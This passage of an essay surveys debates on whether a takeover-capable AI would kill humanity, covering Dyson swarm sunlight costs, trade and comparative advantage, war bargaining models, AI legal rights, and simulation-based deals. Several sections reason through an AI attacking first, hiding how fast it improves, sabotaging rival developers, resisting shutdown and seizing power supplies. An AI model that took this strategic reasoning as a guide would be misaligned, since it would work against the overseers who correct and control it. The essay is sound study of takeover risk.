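or one part in 2.2 billion.

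In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (September 2024), Yudkowsky compared the sunlight that reaches Earth to a sum of money. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, then had about $170 billion. Earth receives a share of the Sun's light equivalent to about $77 of that fortune. Arnault will not send you $77 just because he would hardly miss it. He can easily afford to, but he would also have to want to. Even if he kept spending $77 on random things, he would run out of money after about two billion purchases, and a transfer to your bank account would probably not be among them.

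Readers of *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* objected that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, so someone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. One of them also thought it mattered that we would be asking to keep something we already have, which most people find much easier to agree to than giving a gift.

Both objections are correct about Arnault, but they depend on his having some concern for others, or at least for the law. Yudkowsky was answering people who said that an AI with no such concern would spare us because the solar system is large. He is right to reject their argument, because an AI that gives no weight to our survival and gains nothing else from it has no reason to give up even a little sunlight for us.

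The price may also be a good deal higher than $77. Collectors closer to the Sun than we are must move faster than Earth to stay in orbit, so a hole in a simple swarm would drift away from the line between the Sun and us. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* thinks a hole that follows Earth is possible but not easy to set up. A cruder method is to keep sunlight flowing to the whole of Earth's orbit. At Earth's distance, that means a strip 2πd long and 2R wide, and its share of the sphere is

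(2πd × 2R) / 4πd² = R / d ≈ 4.3 × 10⁻⁵.

This is about one part in 23,000, or about 94,000 times as much light as Earth receives. An ordinary orbit around the Sun always crosses the plane of Earth's orbit or lies in it, so the collectors couldn't avoid the strip. Each would have to turn edge-on as it passed through, and the AI would have to clear away any that broke down there.

These calculations treat the Sun as a point, but it is more than a hundred times as wide as Earth, and we get light from its edges as well as its centre. If the collectors were as close to the Sun as Mercury is, the open strip would have to take up about 0.7 percent of the sphere to leave our sunlight untouched. A second layer farther out could catch most of the light that missed us.

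If the AI wanted only to keep people alive, it could do so with far less sunlight than Earth receives. A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. Earth receives more than 200,000 times as much.

| What the AI gives up | Share of the Sun's output | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Power for eight billion human bodies | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | $0.0004 |
| The light that falls on Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
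| A strip along Earth's whole orbit, with the Sun as a point | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | $7.3 million |
| The same strip with a full-sized Sun and collectors at Mercury's distance | 7 × 10⁻³ | $1.3 billion |

Yudkowsky replies to his opponents that an AI that wanted to keep people alive wouldn't need a large solar system to do it. It could run all of us on 800 gigawatts, a tiny part of the light that falls on Earth. The supplement adds that an AI without that wish will spare the 800 gigawatts only if it prefers the result to everything else it could do with them.

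### Dark, but not necessarily cold

Soares expects Earth to freeze behind a swarm, but that depends on where the swarm's waste heat goes. An AI that uses sunlight for computing turns nearly all of it into heat, which it must radiate away. If a swarm inside Earth's orbit radiated this heat evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much energy as it does now, but as infrared. Plants can't grow on infrared alone, so people who relied on farming would starve even if Earth stayed warm.

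The Earth could also get too hot. According to the supplement, infrared from the panels would cook it unless the AI aimed the infrared carefully. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, calculated that life on Earth could survive a sphere of solar panels around the Sun only if the sphere were wider than Earth's orbit, and even then the planet would warm up. His compromise is a partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun. It would generate 4 percent of the Sun's power and warm the Earth by less than 3 degrees.

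Peters's sphere would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon. Sunlight at that distance is about four and a half times weaker than at Earth, so each panel catches much less. Panels nearer the Sun would run hotter and less efficiently, but an AI that was short of silicon might still give up a lot of power by building so far out. The power it lost by sparing us would then have little to do with how much sunlight Earth blocks.

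### An AI with a smaller appetite

Yudkowsky assumes the AI can always use more energy. He expects training to produce a messy collection of wants, perhaps a hundred, and thinks at least one could probably be served a little better with a little more energy. One such want would be enough to make the AI build a swarm around the whole Sun.

An AI whose wants all had limits, even very high ones, would not have to take all of Earth's sunlight. Suppose it wanted 1 percent of the Sun's output, roughly 200 billion times as much power as humanity uses today. If its collectors took this evenly from all directions, Earth would lose 1 percent of its sunlight and cool by perhaps two degrees at most. That would be bad for farmers, but humanity would survive. It is a separate question whether anyone could build an AI that reliably stops at such a limit.

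Yudkowsky's other answer is that if an AI left us alone, its makers would build another. Cappelen and colleagues say the same about an AI that goes away. Yudkowsky's example is an OpenAI model that escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. So without the assumption of endless appetite, the conclusion is only that some later AI will probably take our sunlight. Even that is doubtful if the AI in the woods is a superintelligence, because it would have a reason to stop OpenAI from building a greedier successor that would threaten its solar panel too.

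### Costs other than sunlight

An AI that gives human lives no weight may still have selfish reasons to spare them. If it would lose more by killing everyone than it would gain from Earth's sunlight, it will leave Earth its sunlight. The sunlight is worth so little to it that even a small loss might be enough to deter it.

Kornetzke points to the risk of war, but that would not deter an AI that was sure to win. By the time it could surround the Sun, it would presumably have won already. It could also block Earth's sunlight without fighting anyone.

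Destroying humanity might also damage the AI's reputation. One of Yudkowsky's readers asked whether Arnault would kill his own mother for $77 if other billionaires were going to hear about it. The AI might someday meet AIs from other parts of the universe, and they might not trust one that had destroyed its makers. Another reader replied that a superintelligence would regard humans as a kind of rock because they are too weak to bargain with, so killing them would break no agreement that another AI cared about. Nobody knows whether there are other AIs or which view they would take. But if sparing us means giving up one part in two billion, even a small chance of needing a good reputation could be enough reason to do it. If it means giving up 0.7 percent, the chance would have to be much higher.

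So if killing us has other disadvantages for the AI, Yudkowsky's argument no longer shows that we would die. It still shows that the size of the solar system is not enough reason for the AI to spare us. If the AI has another reason, such as fear for its reputation, a profitable trade or a slight concern for people, it is much more likely to act on that reason because sparing us would take few of its resources. Redwood Research thinks an AI takeover would probably not end in extinction, but it agrees that everyone would die if the AIs had effectively all the power and no motive to keep people alive.

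### When nobody owns the swarm

So far we have assumed that a single AI decides whether to leave a hole in its swarm of solar collectors for Earth's sunlight. There might instead be thousands of AIs, each with its own collectors. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), a study of how to detect aliens by their waste heat, suggests that a Dyson swarm might grow without central planning, from the rising energy demands of many independent groups.

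This would be worse for us in most cases. No single owner would block much of our light, and none could restore it by holding back, because another would take the light instead. Redwood Research makes a similar point about AIs in an industrial race. If they can't coordinate, an AI that tried to keep people alive might lose a substantial share of its resources to its competitors. Even if most of the AIs wanted little light or left, one that wanted all of it could take it unless the others stopped it.

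A group of AIs would be safer for us than a single one only if some of them wanted Earth to keep its sunlight and were strong enough to make the rest comply. Those AIs would not be indifferent, though they might care about upholding an agreement rather than about us. For example, if they had divided up the solar system by treaty, they might protect Earth's share so that nobody got used to breaking it.

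### Preventing a rival

Soares's third reason, which doesn't depend on energy, is that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might be a real threat to the first. He thinks it would be easier for the AI to take people apart than to watch them closely enough, forever, to be sure they never built one.

His critics answer that the AI needs only to keep people away from powerful computers. One proposes giving every human several small superintelligent police drones, which would let people live as they liked but step in if anyone started building an AI. This would use a tiny part of the solar system's resources. Another critic adds that if the AI could build far better successors than humans can, it should worry more about those than about any AI humans might build.

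A defender of Soares is less sure that drones would be enough. If people lived on for 10³⁶ years, his rough figure for how long life could last in this universe, some mathematical genius might work out how to build an AI without writing anything down, and then run it where the drones couldn't see. He also points out that even a small danger would give the AI reason to kill everyone if it stood to lose more from the danger than from the killing.

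A perfectly indifferent AI in full control would have reason to kill everyone rather than watch them with drones, because the drones need power and repairs for as long as there are people to watch, while killing everyone uses resources only once. But a very small reason to keep people would be enough to justify the drones. The AI's aim here is to stop anyone from building a rival, and it will kill people for that only if killing takes the fewest resources.

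Before the AI is in full control, killing people is unlikely to be the easiest way to stop them from building a rival, because the AI may still need them to keep its electricity running. It could do more by taking control of the few factories that make the most advanced chips, or by sabotaging the companies most likely to build a competitor.

Fear of a rival also wouldn't give an AI a reason to kill everyone. Only a small part of humanity could build a superintelligence soon, and they would need chips, electricity and a lot of money. The AI might have reason to kill them or destroy the industry they depend on, which could kill billions of others. It would have no such reason to hunt down a few thousand survivors on remote islands, whose descendants would need centuries to make a computer chip. If it wanted to be sure about those descendants too, it could leave a drone to monitor them.

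## Would an AI trade with humans or fight them?

An AI that placed no value on human lives would still keep people alive if they gave it something worth more than the resources they use. Optimists often expect this because the economist David Ricardo showed two centuries ago that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything.

### Hot dogs and buns

Yudkowsky accepts the economics. In the MIRI article about sunlight, he explains it with two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, which each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

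| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours (3 × 6 + 2 × 4) and Sylvania needs 50 (3 × 10 + 2 × 10). If Freedonia bakes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, which takes 25 hours. Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, which takes 45 hours. Both countries eat as much as before, but Freedonia works one hour less and Sylvania works five hours less.

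Freedonia could bake 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make one hot dog, while Sylvania could bake only 1.5 in the time it takes to make one of its own. Because Sylvania gives up fewer buns for each hot dog, it has a comparative advantage in hot dogs, even though it is slower at making both hot dogs and buns. If Sylvania trades hot dogs to Freedonia for two buns each, both countries do better than they could alone.

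If Freedonia became a thousand times faster at everything, these ratios would stay the same and the swap would still help both sides. Sylvania would still save five hours, but Freedonia would save only 3.6 seconds, which might not be worth the trouble of arranging it.

### What happened to the horses

The calculation compares trading with not trading, and leaves out conquest. Suppose Freedonia could take Sylvania's farmland and then make everything it wants in 20 hours. That is less than the 25 hours it needs with trade, and Freedonia would have no selfish reason to feed the Sylvanians.

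Yudkowsky gives the example of the Native Americans, whose labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land they lived on. Europeans traded with them, for furs among other things, and took the land anyway. He thinks the same applies to sunlight. People could offer an AI the goods they make with the light that falls on Earth, but the AI could use that light itself, and it would be odd if people could produce more of what the AI values with it than the AI could. He compares this offer to selling Bernard Arnault an Oreo for $77. Even if Arnault valued the biscuit at more than $77, he wouldn't pay that much if he could buy one for less elsewhere.

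He also gives the example of horses. Machines at first increased the demand for them, because horses hauled goods to and from the railway stations. Then cars, lorries and tractors took over their work, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. A horse needs food and land whether or not its work pays for them, and when the work no longer did, owners bred fewer horses and sent many of the rest to slaughter.

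*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that this is not a failure of Ricardo's theory, because the theory applies only to traders who own themselves. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal and made everyone there produce wine or cloth, the dictator would still have reason to divide the work efficiently between the two countries, but whether the Portuguese benefited would depend on what the dictator wanted. In Ricardo's model, a country that turns down a deal goes back to supplying itself, whereas the Portuguese would die if they refused the dictator's terms.

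People with secure ownership of enough land and sunlight could live without selling anything to an AI, just as a horse with secure ownership of a meadow could have ignored the car. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* concludes that an AI will trade with people who already have some guarantee of protection, but that the prospect of trade doesn't make people without one any safer. It also explains why relations between countries are a poor guide to how an AI would treat humans. Countries are very rarely better than their neighbours at everything, and most of the value of an invaded country lies in its people and infrastructure, which take time and effort to rebuild or put to use.

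### Could we hire ants?

Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks we don't trade with ants because we can't communicate with them, a problem an AI would not have with us. The title is a common reply to people who hope that an AI will trade with us. The usual explanation is that ants have nothing we need, and that we could simply take it if they did. Grace thinks this is broadly wrong, because ants could do useful jobs for us, such as working in very small spaces or spying on people unnoticed. But we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay, and they may also lack the concepts, or the memory to keep a promise they made five minutes ago. If we could make them understand that they would find a plate of honey in the garden if they left the house, and might die if they stayed, both sides would gain.

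Grace is probably right about ants, but horses show that communication isn't enough to protect the weaker side. Horses understood people well enough to work for them for thousands of years, but this protected them only while their work was worth more than their feed. A deal with ants would also depend on our having a garden to spare for them. An AI with its own uses for everything it could offer us would find it harder to make a deal.

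### The price of peace

Unlike horses, humans might be able to inflict heavy losses on an AI in a war. If so, the AI could have reason to make concessions to avoid war even if it had no use for human labour. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein studies this possibility using the bargaining model of war from a 1995 paper by the political scientist James Fearon.

Two sides want the same stock of resources, whose total value is 1. If they fight, side A wins with probability p. The winner takes everything except a fraction d, which the war destroys. On average, then,

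A gets p × (1 − d), and B gets (1 − p) × (1 − d).

If the two sides fight, A can expect p × (1 − d) and B can expect (1 − p) × (1 − d), which add up to 1 − d. If they make peace, they have the whole 1 to divide, so some division always gives both of them more than they would expect from fighting, and A should accept any such division. The range of deals that both prefer to war is exactly d wide.

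Suppose humans and an AI are evenly matched and a war would destroy 20 percent of the resources. Each side expects 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer any deal that gives humans between 40 and 60 percent. If the AI would win 99.9 percent of the time, it expects 79.92 percent from fighting and humans expect 0.08 percent. Both would then prefer any deal that gives humans between 0.08 and 20.08 percent.

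| AI's chance of winning | Share destroyed by war | Least humans would accept | Most the AI would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 99.9% | 20% | 0.08% | 20.08% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 0.099% | 1.099% |
| 100% | 1% | 0 | 1% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A superintelligence would probably bargain better than we do, so we should expect a share near the bottom of the range. But if the prize is the Sun's entire output, 0.08 percent is still about 1.8 million times the light that falls on Earth. That light is about one part in two billion of the total, so even an AI that was certain to win would do better to leave it to us if a war would destroy more than that. This assumes that the AI must choose between the deal and war now, and can't wait until a war would destroy less.

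### Why a deal might fail

Goldstein notes that most conflicts don't end in war, but he thinks that the usual causes of war would be unusually strong between humans and AIs. One is disagreement about who would win. Let *h* be the chance of victory that humans give themselves, and *a* the chance that the AI gives itself. A deal that both prefer to war exists only if

(h + a) × (1 − d) < 1.

If a war would destroy 20 percent of the resources, a deal is possible only if *h* and *a*, the humans' and the AI's estimates of their own chances of winning, add up to less than 1.25. The two sides can still agree if each puts its chance at 60 percent, but not if humans put theirs at 60 percent and the AI puts its own at 90 percent. If a war would destroy only 1 percent, the limit falls to about 1.01, so even slight overconfidence rules out a deal.

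Humans and AIs might disagree about their chances of winning a war for many reasons. Nobody knows how to turn an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its odds of winning. No such war has ever happened, and the germs and gases that kill people may not harm a computer. Goldstein also expects many people to think of AIs as docile servants and to put the human chance of victory at 100 percent. Each side may also bluff. The AI could prove its strength by breaking into a secure network, but this would show humans which vulnerability to fix.

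War can also start because a side that is growing stronger may not keep its promises. Suppose the AI would have a 30 percent chance of winning a war today and a 99.9 percent chance in ten years. If humans fight now, they can expect to hold 56 percent of the resources (0.7 × 0.8) permanently. If they wait ten years, they can hope for at most about 20 percent, because the AI can then demand a new deal whatever it promised before. They may therefore attack while they still have a good chance. The AI can foresee this, so it has a reason to attack first or to hide how fast it is improving. Goldstein's examples include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons.

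Some bargains would make one side stronger in every later negotiation. Humans would gain this advantage if the AI agreed to have an off switch, and the AI would gain it if humans let it improve itself. A compromise is hard to find, because even a limited right to self-improvement would make the AI somewhat more powerful.

A war between humans and AIs might also be harder to contain than one between states. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies limit their wars by observing conspicuous lines, such as a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional bombs. Each side stays behind the line because it expects the other to do the same. Goldstein doubts that humans and AIs would find many such lines. AIs may have no civilians, so the two sides could not agree to spare each other's, and AI data centres may be inside human cities. He suggests giving AIs a territory of their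 own, perhaps Antarctica, so that at least its border could serve as a line.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power. He thinks models like this have "no application to humans who step on ant-hills", because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap in power grows. In the table, a superintelligence would be near the bottom row, where the AI always wins and the war destroys nothing. The formulas still work there, but the AI has no reason to offer humans anything.

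Disagreement about the odds would matter less with a superintelligence, because it could probably judge its own chances well, and humans who overrated theirs would attack and lose. The difficulty of keeping promises would matter more. Humans would have the most to bargain with early on, while the AI still needed them to run its power stations, but any deal they made then would have to hold after it stopped needing them. An AI might try to solve this by changing its own code so that it could not break its word. Humans would have to check that it had done so, and nobody can yet reliably read an AI's goals from its inner workings.

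### Contracts for AIs

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib, proposes replacing one enormous bargain with many small ones. The argument starts from current law, under which an AI is the property of the company that made it. If the AI has goals the company doesn't want, the company will try to switch it off or retrain it, with the state's support. The AI will want to prevent this. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack is an attempt to disable the other side permanently, and shutting the AI down counts as one.

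| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The numbers are invented, but their order matters. A side that attacks gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other holds back, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other attacks. Each side therefore attacks no matter what it expects the other to do, and both end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the AI would not help, since it already expects humans to switch it off.

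Humans could give the AI a right not to be deleted while still making it work for them. The AI would then need to get more than 1,000 from obeying, or it would rather fight. Humans would need to keep more than 3,000, or they would rather leave it alone. So there must be more than 4,000 to share. There is enough if a successful attack on a passive opponent is worth 5,000, but if it is worth 3,999, no version of this right can work. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, because every concession leaves humans with less.

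Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which companies already have. A mutual promise never to attack would be useless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But a court could enforce a contract in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. In their model, each such deal is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking.

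Peace is then the best outcome for both sides, but it still depends on trust, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein want humans to grant the rights while AIs are still weak, to show that humans intend to cooperate.

They also offer evidence that trade makes people less violent. Religious conflict is less common today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other. In an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases, though, neither side could cheaply replace the other with machines.

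### How long would the trading last?

The figure of 1,667 deals depends on an odd rule in the model, which gives an attacker 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned from trade. A real AI would keep its earlier earnings, so it would compare the 5,000 with what it expected to earn from future deals. It would attack as soon as it expected fewer than 1,667 more deals, even after a century of successful trade.

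Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, the practice of giving less weight to later gains, and write that including it would generally just mean that more deals were needed. But discounting could also remove the AI's reason to trade. If each deal has more than about a 1 in 1,667 chance of being the last, the expected value of all future deals is less than 5,000, and the AI does better to attack at once.

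The AI's choice therefore depends on whether humans will stay useful to it. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers and is better than people at everything. If it is short of computer chips, it may still hire people to look after its servers, because any chip it uses to control a repair robot can't be used to find primes. People don't need chips to live, so it can pay them in electricity or vaccines.

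If the AI is short of energy, it no longer gains from trading with humans. People need energy too, and robots can do more repairs with the same amount. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would do best to seize the world's power supply and let humans "starve in the dark". They suggest that a powerful AI might build fusion reactors and then run short of chips instead. But an AI that wanted to surround the Sun with solar collectors would presumably still be short of energy, so trade offers the least protection in the case that worries Yudkowsky most.

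Rights could also make AIs more dangerous. An AI with a bank account could buy weapons, political influence or the means to improve itself. Salib and Goldstein admit that an AI we might have defeated could become too powerful to defeat. They would attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on self-improvement without human oversight and an obligation to give regulators records of how it uses its computing power. They would not give AIs a right to privacy or to copy themselves freely. They also suggest building a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked. In the bargaining model, this raises d, the share of the resources that a war destroys, and so widens the range of deals. The system works only if the AI can't disable it first.

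Salib and Goldstein think that granting rights to an AI makes no difference if it can already overpower everyone while losing almost nothing: "We are dead either way." They expect few AIs to be so powerful, because such an AI would have to be nearly certain of winning, and would have to win before people could wreck the things it wanted. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to be about that powerful. Granting AIs rights is therefore mainly a way to keep the peace with weaker AIs. It would help with a superintelligence only if the peace gave people time to prevent one or make it safe.

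### Wolves among the monkeys

Some people are more hopeful because powerful animals often live peacefully beside weaker ones. In Ethiopia, wolves wander through groups of gelada monkeys and leave the young alone, although they could easily eat them. The wolves probably do this because they catch rodents more easily when the monkeys are around. Salib and Goldstein mention small fish that swim safely into predators' mouths and clean their teeth. Humans look after bees because they pollinate crops, usually swim away from jellyfish instead of trying to exterminate them, and rarely think about plankton at all.

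The argument is that rivals with different aims usually cooperate with, avoid or ignore each other, and that greater intelligence is no reason to expect anything else. A superintelligence would be better than we are at killing its rivals, but also at cooperating with them or avoiding them.

Intelligence makes all of these options easier, so we can't infer from the AI's ability to kill us which one it would choose. But the many peaceful relationships in nature are weak evidence that it would choose peace, because we mostly see the species that survived. Hunters wiped out Steller's sea cow, a huge relative of the manatee, within about 27 years of its discovery by Europeans in 1741. Also, most pairs of species hardly compete for anything, whereas an AI might want our land and sunlight.

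Many of nature's truces also last because neither side can easily replace the other. A wolf can't invent a better way to find rodents, and humans still need bees because we have no cheap substitute for most of their pollination. But a superintelligence would be much better at inventing substitutes for whatever we did for it.

Since 1960 the number of horses in the United States has roughly doubled. Few of them do work that a machine couldn't do more cheaply. Most are alive because people enjoy riding them or having them around.

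## Would a little concern for humans keep them alive?

Horses outlasted their usefulness because some people like them, and humans might outlast theirs if an AI likes them. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares agrees that an AI would spare people if it enjoyed having them around more than anything it could build from their atoms. But he thinks that nobody knows how to make such an AI, and that getting one to care about people even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

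Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, replied under the post in 2023 that a tiny amount of concern might be enough. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. The world's output is roughly $100 trillion a year, so a trillionth of it is about $100. Humanity would willingly spend far more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods that most people think don't exist. Because the gain is so small, Christiano argued, even a faint wish to have people alive (or dead) would matter more to the AI than the resources. Concern much too weak to prevent a takeover might therefore still keep people alive afterward.

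Despite his own argument, Christiano put the chance that a takeover kills billions at about 50 percent, though he thought 99 percent was far too high. Soares answered that his post was about an AI that didn't care about humans at all, and added a sentence at the top to say so. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but doubted that it would care about humans themselves.

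### Fourteen minutes or five years

A slight concern for humans might not keep them alive. One reader of the notes on AI takeover from Redwood Research compared it to a taste in fruit. If you value a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents, you buy only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of your fruit budget on apples. An AI that mildly likes having humans around might likewise never choose them over another galaxy.

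Another reader of Redwood Research's notes imagined an AI that loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units for each star it uses. For this AI, killing eight billion people is as bad as losing eight million stars. The philosopher Toby Ord has calculated that each year's delay in leaving Earth puts about three more galaxies out of reach forever, as Matolcsi (2024) reports in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. If each galaxy has 100 billion stars, the AI loses eight million stars for about every 14 minutes of delay, so it would spare humanity only if doing so delayed it by less than that.

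Suppose an AI sets aside a billionth of whatever it owns for keeping people alive. Each year of delay loses it about three galaxies, or one part in five billion of the reachable universe, so it could wait five years. If sparing people takes a few weeks, they survive easily.

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the notes, had the second sort of AI in mind. He finds its attitude natural, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get an extra galaxy. One critic replied that this insensitivity to scale is a human quirk, and that a mind that had it in all its thinking would be worse at many other things. That may be true of insensitivity in general, but an AI could count galaxies correctly and still refuse to kill for them. To do so, it would need something like a rule against killing, not just a liking for humans.

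### Who would get the benefit?

An AI might learn some concern for others from human writing. Christiano argued this in comments on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). Humans care a little about what weaker creatures want, even creatures that can do nothing for them. We are also the only very intelligent species we know of, so he thinks it strange to be confident that an AI would care a million times less than we do.

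Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a long list of accidents. Our ancestors had to trade favours, they used empathy to work out what others were thinking, and they lived among allies. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from this list. He argues that if there are so many routes to kindness, other minds will probably find some of their own. He adds that an AI learns by imitating people who are often kind, and that its training rewards it for seeming kind. But he concedes that training might remove an AI's kindness if kindness lowered its scores, because developers keep training an AI as it grows cleverer, whereas evolution shaped our motives while we were still fairly stupid.

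Soares's main reply was that the AI would act on its concern in some way other than keeping us alive. People who set out to preserve nature might also want to end the suffering of wild animals, and the result might not look much like nature. An AI that cared about something like humans might similarly replace us with a version it preferred. A reader of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* gave the example of chickens. This reader hates factory farming and wishes chickens well, but would not mind at all if the future had none.

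Christiano answered that normal people who want to help a creature pay attention to whether it likes the help. If it would rather die, they try something else or leave it alone. Another reader of *But why would the AI kill us?* thought an AI might learn to respect boundaries. It wouldn't want to create humans if there were none, but it would avoid trampling on those who already existed, as it would with a race of octopus people. Such a value would protect actual people and give the AI no reason to replace them with improved ones.

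This respect is also quite a specific thing to hope for. One of Greenblatt's critics said that if we had good reason to expect it, alignment would be 90 percent solved. Greenblatt replied that humans have some of it although nobody designed them to. But human respect has limits. Another critic imagined a planet whose inhabitants sincerely want to turn themselves and their children into paperclips. Many humans would want to stop them by force, and an AI might find some of our customs just as objectionable.

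By the end of the discussion, Soares had moved somewhat towards the view that an AI might keep existing people around but warp them into something it liked better. Redwood Research counts this as death if the AI alters people drastically without their consent, for instance by rewiring their brains to approve of it.

An AI could do worse things to humans than warp them. One reader of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* pointed out that an AI that inherits a trillionth of our kindness could also inherit a trillionth of our cruelty, such as a taste for watching enemies suffer. The reader thought that, from a selfish point of view, it might be better if the AI simply killed everyone. Christiano agreed that an AI might have wishes about humans that conflict with their own. He disagreed only with the claim that it would probably have no wishes about them at all.

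### Does concern survive a change of scene?

Developers cannot train an AI by letting it conquer the world and then correcting its behavior, so any concern it showed for its makers after defeating them would have to carry over from much more ordinary situations.

Some experiments suggest that values can carry over from training to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. Although this training was about other people's choices, the models' misbehaviour fell to about zero in a test where they faced fictional dilemmas themselves. Models also improved when trained on stories of AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test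 but not on separate audits.

So a model's training material seems to matter a good deal, and practising the right answers may teach it little beyond those answers. But Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that the company's efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

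These results are compatible, since training can carry over in some cases and fail in many others. For Christiano's argument, it would only have to carry over slightly, because a model that lost most of its good character in a new situation might still have a billionth of it left. But behaviour that depends on a narrow context might disappear completely outside it, and no experiment can detect a billionth of anything in a model's values. The models tested also had no prospect of ruling the world and far less than a galaxy to gain from behaving badly. A model's statement that it cares is weak evidence, because some models have called an act harmful and then done it.

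### Someone else might pay

An AI that cared nothing for humans might still keep a few alive, or record their brains, if it expected to meet aliens some day. It could sell the humans or the recordings to aliens who wanted other species to survive. Soares finds the sale of brain recordings plausible, but he regards it as an exotic afterlife and doesn't think it's what people have in mind when they ask whether the AI will leave them alone.

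A critic of Redwood Research added that the aliens would need a particular kind of kindness, one that left them sad that humans were gone in a way that a trillion other happy beings couldn't make up for. Greenblatt answers that if sparing people takes a billionth of the AI's resources, a small minority of rich aliens could easily pay the AI to do it.

Matolcsi thinks other humans could reward an AI for sparing us. If people somewhere build a safe superintelligence and then settle much of the universe, they could run a great many simulations of worlds like ours, each containing a young AI that has just taken over. The simulators would give an AI ten real planets if it prevented anyone from building another dangerous AI and rewrote its own code so that it would leave humans in peace for at least a billion years. It would have to do both before it became clever enough to find out whether its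 world was real.

An AI that had just taken over the real Earth couldn't be sure that it wasn't in one of these simulations. Let *q* be the probability it gives to being in one. If it spares humanity, it gains ten planets if its world is simulated and gives up one planet if its world is real. An AI that simply wants as many planets as possible should therefore spare humanity when

10 × q > 1 × (1 − q),

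which means when *q* is more than 1/11, or about 9 percent. The real price would be higher if sparing people also delayed the AI's expansion, but the simulators could raise the reward.

Soares doubts that enough humans would succeed to trade for the others' survival. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe keeps splitting into branches where different things happen. If success requires 75 coin flips to all go our way, humanity succeeds in only one branch in about 4 × 10²², and the survivors there could hardly buy a single star for all the other branches. Matolcsi replies that the AI should also consider branches that split from ours 200 years ago and any other civilisations like ours, and that some of these may have had much better chances.

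Matolcsi's readers raised two more objections. The first is that a victorious AI could run its own simulations to reassure its younger self that killing humans is safe. Matolcsi thinks it would struggle to offer more than humans would, because planets are the main thing either side has to give up, and some people would give many planets to save one Earth. The second is that humans would have no clear reason to hand over the planets when the time came. They would have been safe for perhaps a million years by then, and a promise somebody made in 2024 can't bind them. Matolcsi shares this worry. He wants to promise now because he suspects that his future self, with nothing left to fear, will think of better uses for the planets.

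Evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL, is a similar idea that needs no simulations. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* explains the reasoning. If the universe is big enough, it contains many agents that make decisions much as you do, so your choice is evidence of theirs. Suppose there are 1,000 such agents, including you, who have different private aims but all value some common good. If you move a dollar from your private aim to the common good, you should expect the other 999 to do the same, so $1,000 goes to the common good. This is worth doing if you value a dollar spent on the common good more than a thousandth as much as a dollar spent on your private aim.

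Christiano thinks this kind of reasoning could give an AI a tiny bit of concern for anything that matters a lot to evolved civilisations, presumably including their survival. Soares says that ECL has looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has examined it closely. He also argues that sophisticated decision theory doesn't make an AI friendly. Such an AI cooperates if it expects others to act differently as a result, but we would be just as helpless whether it planned to spare us or not. An AI might also consider only what its actions cause, as many people do, in which case distant agents who think like it would give it no reason to spare us.

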